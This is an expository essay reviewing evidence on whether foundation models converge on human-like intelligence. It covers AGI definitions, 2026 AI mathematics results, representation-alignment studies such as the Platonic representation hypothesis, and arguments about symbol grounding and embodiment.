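# Are foundation models converging on human-like general intelligence? The evidence from multimodal models, humanoid robots and active inference

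## What would it mean for AI to become intelligent in a human-like way?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples, but the approach also works outside language. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) mentions foundation models that predict protein structures and others that control robots. Some researchers and companies expect foundation models to eventually learn and think much as people do, while others think the resemblance is mostly superficial. A fair amount of this disagreement comes from the word "human-like", which covers several different claims.

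A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets those numbers using general data, before any adaptation to a task. In a language model's pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, then repeats the process on more text, for trillions of words.

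The network learns some French and geography because they help it make predictions, even though nobody sets it the task of learning either. In *AI Is Evolving*, Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika attribute much of the generality of today's systems to this generic first stage of training. Developers sharpen particular skills only afterwards, through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

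A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound and video. Developers typically convert images and sounds into lists of numbers like those that represent words inside the network, so one model can process them together. Many researchers hope that training a model this way will give it a world model, an internal model of the environment's hidden states and how actions change them. A person who sees a ball roll behind a sofa and expects to find it by moving the sofa is using a world model. Embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts, so that its actions change what it senses next.

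### Four kinds of likeness

"AI is converging on human intelligence" can mean at least four things:

1. Performance. The system gets the results that people get, over some range of tasks.
2. Internal representation. The system's internal states sort the world the way human minds do, so that (for instance) two photographs which people find alike also produce similar activity in the network.
3. Learning process. The system acquires its abilities by similar means, from a similar kind and amount of experience.
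4. Causal and developmental structure. The system's knowledge separates causes from things that merely occur together, and it builds on something like the early grasp of objects, agents, number and space that psychologists find in infants.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A pocket calculator does long division better than anyone, but it doesn't learn and has nothing inside that resembles a person's sense of number. A one-year-old learns in the human way and has the human developmental structure, but she can't divide anything. If a network sorted photographs into the same groups as people do, but needed hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to learn how, its representations would be human-like but its way of learning would not.

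Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates two dimensions of performance, how good a system is and how general it is. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived when machines "started to have language", because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another researcher in the article, disagrees and thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet first. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn better. The two could agree on every test score and still disagree, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about performance and Bach is mostly talking about learning.

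One response is that only performance matters. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that people say both birds and planes have "wings" because the two kinds do the same job, although they work differently. They argue that if the concern is purpose, it doesn't matter that a plane flies in its own way, and that the same is true of intelligence. They grant that language models have no bodies, life stories or kin, and think these differences affect the ethical and legal status of AI but not what it can do.

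That seems right for anyone who wants to know whether a system can do a given job under conditions like those of the test, but it is less convincing as a guide to what the system will do elsewhere. A person who knew flight only from birds might expect an airliner to be able to land on a branch. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes a corresponding point about minds. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and their skill is good evidence of that ability. A chess program can reach the same skill by another path, so its skill is not good evidence that it has the same ability. When people see a machine do something hard and conclude that it must also be able to do various easier things, they are assuming, without having checked, that it learned as a person would.

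### Two definitions of general intelligence

In September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. There are candidate tests, including two that are nearly opposites.

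Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and takes account of three quantities: the system's priors (what it has built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks demand generalisation beyond that experience. In rough form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages over the tasks. The reason for the denominator is that developers can otherwise "buy" as much skill as they like, either by writing the answers into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Imagine two programs that start with equal priors and reach the same strength at a new board game, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. A skill test rates them as equals. On Chollet's measure the program that needed a thousand games is far more intelligent.

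The formal version distinguishes an "intelligent system", which takes in experience of a task, from the "skill program" it produces to do the task. A training algorithm for game-playing networks is an intelligent system, and the finished network it outputs for one game is a skill program, fixed at what the system had learned by then. Foundation models are hard to classify this way. One could say that the trained model is a skill program and that any intelligence belongs to the training procedure, which looks very inefficient by human standards. But a trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples within a conversation, so the model itself looks like an intelligent system, with pretraining supplying a very large set of priors. Either way, the priors and experience in the denominator are huge, and there is no agreed method for quantifying them.

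Chollet's practical answer was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language or acquired facts and assume only core knowledge, the early understanding of objects, agents, number and space that developmental psychologists find in infants. In principle, neither schooling nor training data should be enough for a high score. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, under one of two test set-ups, but the benchmark's organisers caution that this would not prove AGI. Chollet also thinks it is a mistake to aim for absolute generality, since human minds are specialised too. People handle two-dimensional navigation puzzles very well, three-dimensional ones worse, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet uses "general"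 to mean general over the range of things that humans can do.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take the other approach and measure the abilities themselves. For them an AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They borrow their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists arrived at it by giving people large numbers of different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten abilities, each worth ten points out of a hundred, and they scored two OpenAI models from 2023 and 2025:

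| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most informative scores are the zeros both models received for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who are much more inclined to say that AGI is already here, describe the same limitation: what a model picks up in a conversation lasts only while it stays in the context window, the text the model can process at once, and the model's parameters do not change. So even a test of performance will reveal a difference in how models and humans learn if it measures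 performance over weeks.

How much a single zero lowers the total depends on how the scores are averaged. The total in the table is a plain average, so a strong score in one ability makes up for a weak one elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this because a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and it compares models using averages that tolerate imbalance to different degrees. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total falls from 57% to zero.

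*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open whether showing an ability only when prompted is enough. The ten-part list is based on how abilities vary among humans, so it may poorly describe a system whose strengths and weaknesses cluster differently.

The scores are also old. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced it several times, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures for machine ability from the table. Current models would presumably do better on several rows, though not on mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks.

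### The uneven record of 2026

That last detail matters because AI has since changed most in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that a few years ago people made fun of language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

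djbinder (the AI risk researcher Damon Binder) ranked open mathematics problems by how much attention they get, and Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the tally for the top 300. Of the 95 settled in 2026, AI systems, or people working with them, settled 88, and people working alone settled the other seven.

In early October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most are general arguments, which a lucky search for one odd case could not have produced. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten, though a human mathematician with that record would still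 be the most productive in history.

None of this earns a point on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. Their mathematics section stops at calculus, about where a well-educated adult stops, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points as GPT-5. They also deliberately leave out motor skills, so the scale doesn't reflect that household robots are still unreliable at chores most teenagers can manage. Chollet's definition would give some credit for the mathematics, because solving open problems requires generalising beyond the training data, but it would lower the score because the model had trained on more text than a mathematician could read in many lifetimes.

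AI models therefore perform at a high level in some fields, and arguments against convergence that depend on denying this are out of date. The dispute is now about how human-like and how broad their intelligence is. The proofs don't show whether the models represent numbers as mathematicians do, or whether they could have learned the subject from only a shelf of textbooks. They are also little evidence of breadth, since robots were clumsy in the same year that AI achieved superhuman results in mathematics.

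People who expect the gap between foundation models and human intelligence to close look to three routes. Multimodal training adds sight and sound to text. Embodiment has models control bodies, including humanoid robots that learn household work from recordings of people or from their own practice. Active inference, the theory that agents perceive, learn and act to minimise a single quantity called free energy, would change how the systems learn, and Paolo and colleagues want to combine it with embodiment. Critics raise two main objections. The first is that foundation models learn which things go together without learning what causes what. The second is that children start with basic expectations about objects and other people and then learn a great deal from little experience, and critics doubt that more data or a body will give a model the same foundation.

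## Do multimodal models come to represent the world as people do?

Most large developers have already adopted multimodal training. A model that describes photographs well could still sort their contents in a way that no person would, so researchers also compare its internal states with those of other models, with people's judgements and with brain scans.

### How images and text enter one model

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so an image has to become a series of vectors too. The standard method is to cut the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers (three colour values for each of its 256 pixels), and the network multiplies these by a table of learned parameters to produce one vector per patch. It also adds numbers that mark the patch's position in the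 picture. The network's layers can then process these vectors in the same way as vectors for words.

Developers train such systems in two main ways, which they often combine. One is contrastive training, which matches pairs such as pictures and captions. In CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, one network turns pictures into vectors and another does the same for captions. The dot product of two vectors is a number that is large when they point the same way. For each batch of captioned pictures, the training program raises the dot product of every picture with its own caption and lowers it for every mismatched pair. The other way is to put picture patches and words into one sequence and train a network to predict the next token, with the same penalty as for a text-only model.

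*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual multimodal model as an encoder for images or sound, a language model, and an interface that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. The interface can be very simple. In an experiment cited in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a single linear map (multiplication by one table of numbers) was enough to connect a vision model to a separately trained language model, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them. This suggests that the two models represent the world in related ways.

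### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a capable enough model should recover that world from either.

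"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why models' representations might converge. A representation that serves many tasks must meet many constraints, and fewer representations meet all of them. Larger networks can form a wider range of representations, so if there is one best representation, two large networks are more likely than two small ones to both come near it. Training also tends to find simple solutions, especially in large networks, which makes two networks less likely to settle on different, needlessly complicated ones.

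There is also a mathematical argument, for an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose contrastive training teaches a network which observations tend to occur close together in time. The best solution makes the dot product of two observations' vectors equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments, and occur together in 0.5%, the ratio to chance is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. The frequencies are the same whether one records the events with a camera or in words, so a vision network and a language network should end up with the same table of similarities. But the proof holds only if every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, with nothing lost in either.

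Real data on colour give the idea some support. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are in two ways, first from which colours appear close together in the pixels of photographs and then from how language models represent colour words. Both results roughly resembled the layout of colours in human perception.

To compare whole networks, they run a vision model on a set of pictures and a language model on the captions. For each item they list its *k* nearest neighbours according to each model, then calculate what share of the two lists is the same. The score, called mutual nearest-neighbour alignment, is the average of those shares. Here is an invented example with five items and *k* = 2:

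| Item | Nearest two by picture | Nearest two by caption | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | tennis ball, banana | banana, canary | 0.5 |
| Banana | lemon, canary | lemon, canary | 1 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, canary | racket, lemon | 0.5 |
| Racket | tennis ball, banana | tennis ball, lemon | 0.5 |
| Canary | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, banana | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 3, so the score is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. This is only 0.1 above the average for random lists, which is 0.5 because each list contains two of the four possible neighbours. For *n* items and lists of *k* neighbours, the average for random lists is *k* ÷ (*n* − 1).

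Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Better language models scored higher against vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average. They left open whether that means strong alignment plus some noise, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also grant that some information exists in only one medium, such as what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, which no description quite conveys, or a belief in the freedom of speech, which is hard to draw.

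### Later tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that big networks can get high similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. On many measures, longer vectors look more alike even when their numbers are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

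Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore shared more neighbours with vision models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. The team calls this weaker claim the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's pupil. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only when researchers count shared neighbours.

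*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the evidence from shared neighbours. In a pool of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a loosely related vehicle because the pool has nothing closer, and both models will pick it. In a pool of millions, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million, the shared-neighbour score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

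That score is still far above chance, and requiring two models to share the same ten neighbours out of 15 million is a strict test. But strictness alone can't explain the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged pools. The score for vision against language also held steady when *k* was kept at 1% of the pool as the pool grew. The most likely explanation is that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the things within each category differently.

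Missing detail in the captions accounts for only part of this. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer and longer captions for photographs, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words, well short of the agreement between two vision models. The tendency for more capable language models to align better with vision models may also be weakening. Across 55 language models, including recent ones, they found that alignment no longer rose in line with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it partly did for tests closer to plain text prediction.

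Some philosophers object to the "reality" part of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the vectors align across media but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because the endpoint in the proof is a probability distribution over events. A distribution is not a representation, so it is unclear how representations could converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations cannot settle what an internal state is about. Suppose a unit in a network is active for horses and for cows at dusk. It might represent "horse" and sometimes make errors, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and make none. Two networks with such a unit would match perfectly in either case.

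### Comparisons with people

Those scores don't involve people. To find out how people sort objects, psychologists often show them three and ask which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes the dataset behind much of this work, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

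*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with about 4.7 million answers from each of two models, collected to match an existing set of 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 objects. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the models are older. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and definitions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures.

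The next step was to fit a statistical model to the answers. It gives every object a score of zero or more on each of several dimensions, and the similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their scores. The predicted probability that someone puts A with B and leaves out C is

exp(*s*AB) ÷ [exp(*s*AB) + exp(*s*AC) + exp(*s*BC)]

and a program adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the answers as well as possible. Nobody specifies the dimensions in advance. Researchers name them afterwards by looking at which objects score highest, and many turn out to be things like "animal-related" or "food-related".

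Human answers had yielded 66 dimensions, so Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model. Of these, 42 of Gemini's and 31 of GPT-3.5's correlated with a human dimension at above 0.4. Neither model had a dimension for red or for black. Where people chose the odd one out by colour, GPT-3.5 could choose by something like whether the objects were protective.

Du and colleagues also used brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They compared how similar the brain activity was for each pair of scenes with how similar the dimension scores were. Gemini's dimensions matched the brain data about 85% as well as the dimensions from human answers did, and GPT-3.5's about 60% as well. The match was strong in regions that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places.

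Gemini's lead may not be due to images, because the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. Other studies do suggest that images help. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing people and models on about 4,442 words. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), associated GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 with its additional training on images. Still, text seems to contain a lot of what people know about objects. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only on text can form concepts that predict human judgements and match brain activity.

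A more serious problem is that the 42 out of 66 comes from the models' answers, and Du and colleagues had no access to the internal states of GPT-3.5 or Gemini. They did have access to those of Qwen2-VL, an open model. The similarities implied by its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, while the similarities between its internal image vectors correlated at only 0.42. Those vectors came from the image encoder, so later layers may be closer to people. Even so, human-like answers are weak evidence that a model represents the world internally as people do.

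In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested the internal vectors of vision models directly. They collected human judgements at three levels, from broad distinctions (is a dog more like a fish or a chair?) to fine ones within a category. The table gives the percentage of trials on which a model's vectors implied the same odd one out of three images as most people chose, where guessing would score 33%.

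| Judgement | Ordinary vision models | After fine-tuning on human-like judgements | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| At the edge of a category | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

(A model can beat the agreement between people because individuals often differ from the majority.)

Ordinary models did well at the boundaries between categories but badly on broad distinctions. One represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Google DeepMind (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature*, gave the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car but may miss what a car and an aeroplane have in common.

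To fine-tune the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large vision model until it predicted human odd-one-out answers. They used it to label many new triplets, then trained other models on those labels. This moved lizards closer to other animals in the models' representations. It also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when the models had to classify images from one labelled example per class. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) applies a related idea to multimodal language models.

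So a more human-like arrangement was useful, but neither standard training nor adding language had produced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model trained on images and text, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better unmodified vision models, but did substantially worse than the fine-tuned ones.

### Networks with the same output and different internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that a network's internals can be disorganised even when its output is a perfect match. They chose networks small enough to inspect completely. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. Plotting one unit's activity across all the pixels gives another picture, which shows exactly what that unit contributes.

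Kumar and colleagues studied a network from Picbreeder that drew a skull. Picbreeder users bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked, while a program mutated and recombined the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train another network to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical, but the bred network built its skull from orderly parts. Changing one of its weights could produce a sensible variation, such as a mouth opening or closing. Similar changes to the trained network tended to wreck the picture.

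They call the disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as if a model had one way of adding numbers in calculus and another in physics. It is entangled when things that ought to be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the foliage behind it. Ideally, the network would have one mechanism for each concept, with no interference between them.

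This is awkward for the simplicity argument of Huh and colleagues, because an orderly solution existed and gradient descent didn't find it. They could reply that the bias towards simplicity is stronger in larger networks, and a network that draws one skull is tiny. Kumar and colleagues describe Picbreeder as a toy domain and offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis, and they don't think that every use of gradient descent must have the same result.

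*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) supports them on that last point, finding that gradient descent reached orderly solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) examined the breeding method instead by rerunning Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the images in place of people. One of the resulting skulls fell between the two originals. It mostly remained a skull when the researchers changed the network's weights, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or the mouth.

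Kumar and colleagues expected fracture to do the most harm at the edge of human knowledge, where training data is scarce and a model has to extend general principles. If large models were badly fractured, we would therefore expect them to struggle with open problems in mathematics. The proofs of 2026 suggest otherwise, at least in this field. Large models may be less fractured than the skull network, or a model may be able to accomplish a lot with redundant mechanisms. We can't tell which from the proofs, because either kind of network could produce a correct proof, just as either could produce a correct picture of a skull.

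### Likeness to people or shared training data?

Models that resemble each other may not resemble people, partly because people produced nearly all the data. People wrote the text and captions, and chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Two models could agree because both learned human ways of sorting things from this data, without either having learned the structure of reality independently. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain the agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers also influence the models, since they often set out to imitate human reasoning and tend to keep the designs that succeed.

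In that case the likeness to people would be real but partly copied. The Platonic hypothesis makes the stronger prediction that a capable model would reach the same representation from data that people had no hand in producing. Testing that would require something like uncaptioned video from cameras that nobody aimed, which is very different from the training sets in these studies.

Human labels can't be the whole explanation, though. A version of DINOv2, which learns from photographs without labels or captions, did best of the ordinary models on Muttenthaler and colleagues' broad distinctions, scoring 57%. A classifier trained on human category labels did worst, at 36%, hardly better than guessing. Labels seem to teach a network to tell categories apart, but not which categories belong together.

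The results also suggest that models can agree with each other where they differ from people. Vision and language models share mostly broad structure, yet ordinary vision models matched human judgements worst on broad distinctions. The two studies used different pictures and measures, so this comparison is loose. A model can also contain information that people use without using it the way they do. Huh and colleagues found that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive colours, but GPT-3.5 had no dimension for red when it judged objects.

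For these reasons, agreement between models is poor evidence that they resemble people, and studies that ask people directly are much better evidence. Those studies have so far relied mostly on still pictures, often of single objects. Kadambi and colleagues describe a different test, the point-light display, in which a few dots mark the joints of a human body. People recognise the figure easily. One model, given a slightly rotated display, said it appeared to be a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier versions, but small rotations could still cause it to make errors. Kadambi and colleagues attribute the human ability to people's long experience of moving their own bodies.

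## Does intelligence need a body?

If people recognise a human figure in a few moving dots because they have spent their lives moving, other kinds of understanding may also depend on having a body. Some supporters of embodied AI think that nearly all of it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Symbols mean something to a system only if they have grounding, a link to the things in the world that they stand for.
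2. Grounding comes from acting on things and feeling what happens.
3. Text, pictures and video that other people have collected supply neither the action nor the feeling.
4. So a model trained on such data won't understand the world, however many kinds of data its developers add.

The steps come from different authors, and some people who accept that symbols need grounding deny that it takes a body.

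### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read. Someone who already speaks another language might manage by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world, as cryptologists sometimes do with ancient scripts. A learner with no first language would go from definition to definition without ever finding out what any word means. Harnad thought the symbolic AI of the time was in the same position. It manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and the symbols had meaning only to the people who interpreted them.

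Harnad thought the obvious remedy, attaching a camera, underestimated the problem, because most of the difficulty is in picking out the things that words refer to. He proposed that a neural network would learn from sensory images which features distinguish horses from everything else, and "horse" would become the name for whatever had those features. Once enough words were grounded this way, the rest could be learned from definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a single sentence.

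This solution relies more on the senses than on action, and it is fairly close to CLIP, which also learns which visual features go with which words. So the 1990 argument is a much better objection to a rule-based program than to a multimodal model. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad argues that GPT-4 doesn't understand language, because its words lack direct sensorimotor grounding, which requires both sensing and movement. He would want a robot that people couldn't tell apart from a person by its words or actions.

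The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and following a program's rules by hand, producing perfect Chinese replies without understanding a word of them. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) notes that, in this argument, adding cameras and microphones still wouldn't make the whole system understand Chinese. Harnad disagrees about robots, arguing that Searle could carry out every step of a chatbot's program but couldn't become a robot that way, because sensing and moving are physical processes and not just calculations.

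Some philosophers also think text may be enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests that symbols can get their meaning from other symbols, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) denies. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take a position in between. They agree that a system's internal states need a link to the world, but they think language can provide it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium. Their statements can still be about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who have handled it, and a language model is another link in that chain.

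Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that a representation can be wrong about the world. Predicting the next token only gives a model a way to be wrong about text. But developers also fine-tune chatbots by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, and they typically tell the raters to prefer truthful ones, so success then depends partly on the facts.

By this standard a text-only chatbot does better than CLIP, whose training never rewarded truth. A body doesn't automatically help either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps for the robot, but nobody trained the model on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière rate more highly an agent in a simulated room that learned the names of objects and earned rewards for fetching the right ones. They conclude that multimodal data and embodiment are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

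One could object that raters reward what they believe, and their beliefs can be false, although human testimony has the same weakness. More importantly, Coelho Mollo and Millière are discussing only reference. They don't claim that the models understand anything, and they point out that cells in the visual cortex can represent edges without knowing what an edge is. A model could therefore refer to fragile cups without knowing how to pick one up.

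### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known evidence that action matters comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other one around. The passenger saw much the same things but could not control its own movement. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, where a sheet of glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other. The walkers could tell the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

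Paolo and colleagues cite this experiment in arguing that AI should learn by interacting with its surroundings. The experiment is relevant because a model trained on video, like the passenger, receives images that change when somebody else moves.

In a 1970 follow-up by Hein and colleagues, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. On the cliff, it succeeded with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other, so the passengers' trouble in the original experiment wasn't a general reluctance to move. In another follow-up, passengers that were later allowed to walk learned a simple visual skill, but they needed more hours of practice than kittens that had walked from the start.

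Other researchers had difficulty replicating the original experiment. In 1988 Walk and colleagues tested whether the passengers had simply paid less attention. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to judge depth, even though they hadn't walked. Experiments on people who wore prisms that shifted their view also gave inconsistent results. Held's team found that people adapted when they moved themselves but not when an experimenter moved them. Other researchers found that people adapted after passive movement, or without moving at all.

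So action probably helps animals learn from what they see, partly by making them attend to it, but walking isn't the only thing that can do this. The skills in these tests were also quite narrow, and judging the depth of a drop is very different from understanding language.

Kretch, Franchak and Adolph (2014) describe seeing as a process that involves the whole body, and cite studies suggesting that infants' language develops faster once they start to walk. But walking can't be necessary, because many children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never walk and have ordinary intelligence. People born blind also learn to talk and reason, and can learn from conversation that orange is more like red than like blue.

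Proponents of embodiment reasonably reply that these people still have bodies and still act. A blind child learns what things do by handling them. A child who can't walk can look around, cry for food, or ask for a toy and see whether anyone brings it. Both get hungry, tired and cold. Paolo and colleagues don't require vision, and mention organisms that rely on chemical or electric sensing. Nobody has grown up with no means of acting and no bodily needs, so human disability can't show that intelligence is possible without a body.

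But this reply makes the requirement much easier to meet. If asking for a toy counts as acting on the world, an AI agent that runs code and reads the result seems to be acting too. Paolo and colleagues accept something close to this. They count a network router as embodied if it learns from the traffic and adapts to it. They also consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than chatbots are, because those systems learn from how users respond and sometimes show people things just to find out what they like. On this definition, foundation models that learn by trial and error in software already have some of what embodiment is supposed to provide. A stricter definition would exclude them, but the more it depends on particular senses or limbs, the harder it is to explain the intelligence of people who lack them.

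### What passive data contain

Spiegel (2025), in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, argues that predicting text gives a model only a superficial grasp of the world. People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A model could instead treat it as a kind of grammatical mistake, having learned from a vast amount of text that "apple" can come before "is in the fridge" but not the other way round. With enough rules like this, it would seem to know about sizes. Spiegel conjectures that language models work roughly this way.

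Both sides cite an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves and found that they could work out the position on the board from its internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this could be a case where predicting the next token requires learning the rules of a small world. Spiegel points out that the network also relied on shortcuts, such as treating square B4 as empty if "B4" hadn't appeared before "A4" in the list, which isn't always right. He adds that even a perfect result would prove little about physical tasks, because people can play Othello with pen and paper but can't wash dishes that way.

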